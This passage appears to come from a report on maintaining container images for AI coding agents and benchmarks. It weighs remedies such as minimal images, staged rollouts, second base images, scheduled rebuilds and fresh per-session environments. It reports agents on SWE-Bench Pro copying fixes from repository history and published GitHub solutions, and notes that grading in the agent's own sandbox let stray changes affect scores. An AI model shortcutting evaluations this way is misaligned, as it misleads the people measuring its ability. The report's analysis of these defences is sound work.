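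Anyone who repairs an image has to make sure that the agent uses the repaired version. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes this point about a SWE-Bench Pro task in which an agent had copied the fix from the repository's history. Correcting the recipe doesn't help researchers who still start the old stored image. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting the later history each time a container starts, which works even with an old image. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that benchmarks document their cleaning and preferably automate it, and warns that an agent may find the same answer through a web search.

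Network access also affected results on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their new version of the benchmark therefore removes later repository history and allows connections only to the model.

They also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly because of unclear instructions and faulty tests. This took 23 engineers 404 hours. Because the benchmark is shared, everyone who uses it benefits from work that few would have done alone. But old and new scores are no longer comparable, so researchers have to test their earlier models again.

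### What the remedies reduce and what they cost

| Remedy | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal image | Flaws in programs that nobody needs | Flaws in libraries that almost every image contains | Missing tools, or more images to maintain |
| Staged rollout | A faulty new version reaching everyone at once | Malicious code with no visible effect | Later security fixes for most users |
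| Second independent base | Losing every deployment at once | Flaws in components that both images contain | Twice the testing and patching |
| Scheduled rebuild | Known flaws that already have a fix | Malicious or faulty new packages | Testing, and occasional breakage |
| Fresh environment per session | Leftover files and contamination between users | Every flaw in the image or snapshot | Start-up time |

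A minimal image suits a team with one kind of project. A vendor with many kinds of customers has to maintain a separate image for each, which may slow down every patch. If the image lacks a tool, the agent will try to download it, and the operator has to open the network or accept that the task fails. Allowing more downloads could easily weaken security more than the smaller image improves it.

In a staged rollout, the operator gives a new version to a few deployments before the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 deployments in the earlier example get it 3 days early. If it breaks their builds, the other 950 never receive the faulty version. But if it contains an urgent fix, those 950 stay exposed for 5 days instead of 2, which raises the expected number of compromises from 0.67 to about 1.6. Operators should therefore be able to shorten the stages for security fixes. Staging also protects poorly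 against something like the XZ backdoor, which would probably have shown no effect on 50 deployments in 3 days.

With a second base image, the company could run 500 deployments on each. If each image has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing everything falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 1% to 1.99% because either image could fail. Shared components reduce the benefit. If they account for half of each image's risk, the chance of losing everything is about 0.5%. If the same staff need 4 days to patch two images instead of 2 days to patch one, the expected number of compromises doubles.

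The second base may be more useful as a spare. If the company has to withdraw one image, it can move its agents to the other and keep working. This only works if the company regularly tests its projects on both images, because the spare may lack a tool they need, such as a compiler.

Scheduled rebuilds address the most common problem in the Docker Hub studies. With a weekly rebuild, a released fix waits 3.5 days on average and 7 at most. But a rebuild can also install new malicious code. Some teams may want to take security fixes immediately but delay ordinary updates, so that other people have time to discover problems. A delay of a few days wouldn't have been enough for XZ, because Debian's images of 11 March predate the discovery by more than two weeks. The schedule also has to cover any snapshots made from the image.

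Starting a fresh environment for each session takes time, but an operator can reduce the delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running. Fresh environments are also useful for checking an agent's work. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used, so changes outside the agent's submitted code could affect the grade. Dan and colleagues now apply the submitted code to a fresh copy of the image and test it there. A company that uses agents to write software could do the same before accepting their changes.

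For most operators, fresh environments and regular rebuilds should come first. They address problems that are already common, and an operator can automate both. A second base is harder to justify unless the operator runs many deployments or must keep running when one image fails. A small team that maintains two images may let both fall out of date.
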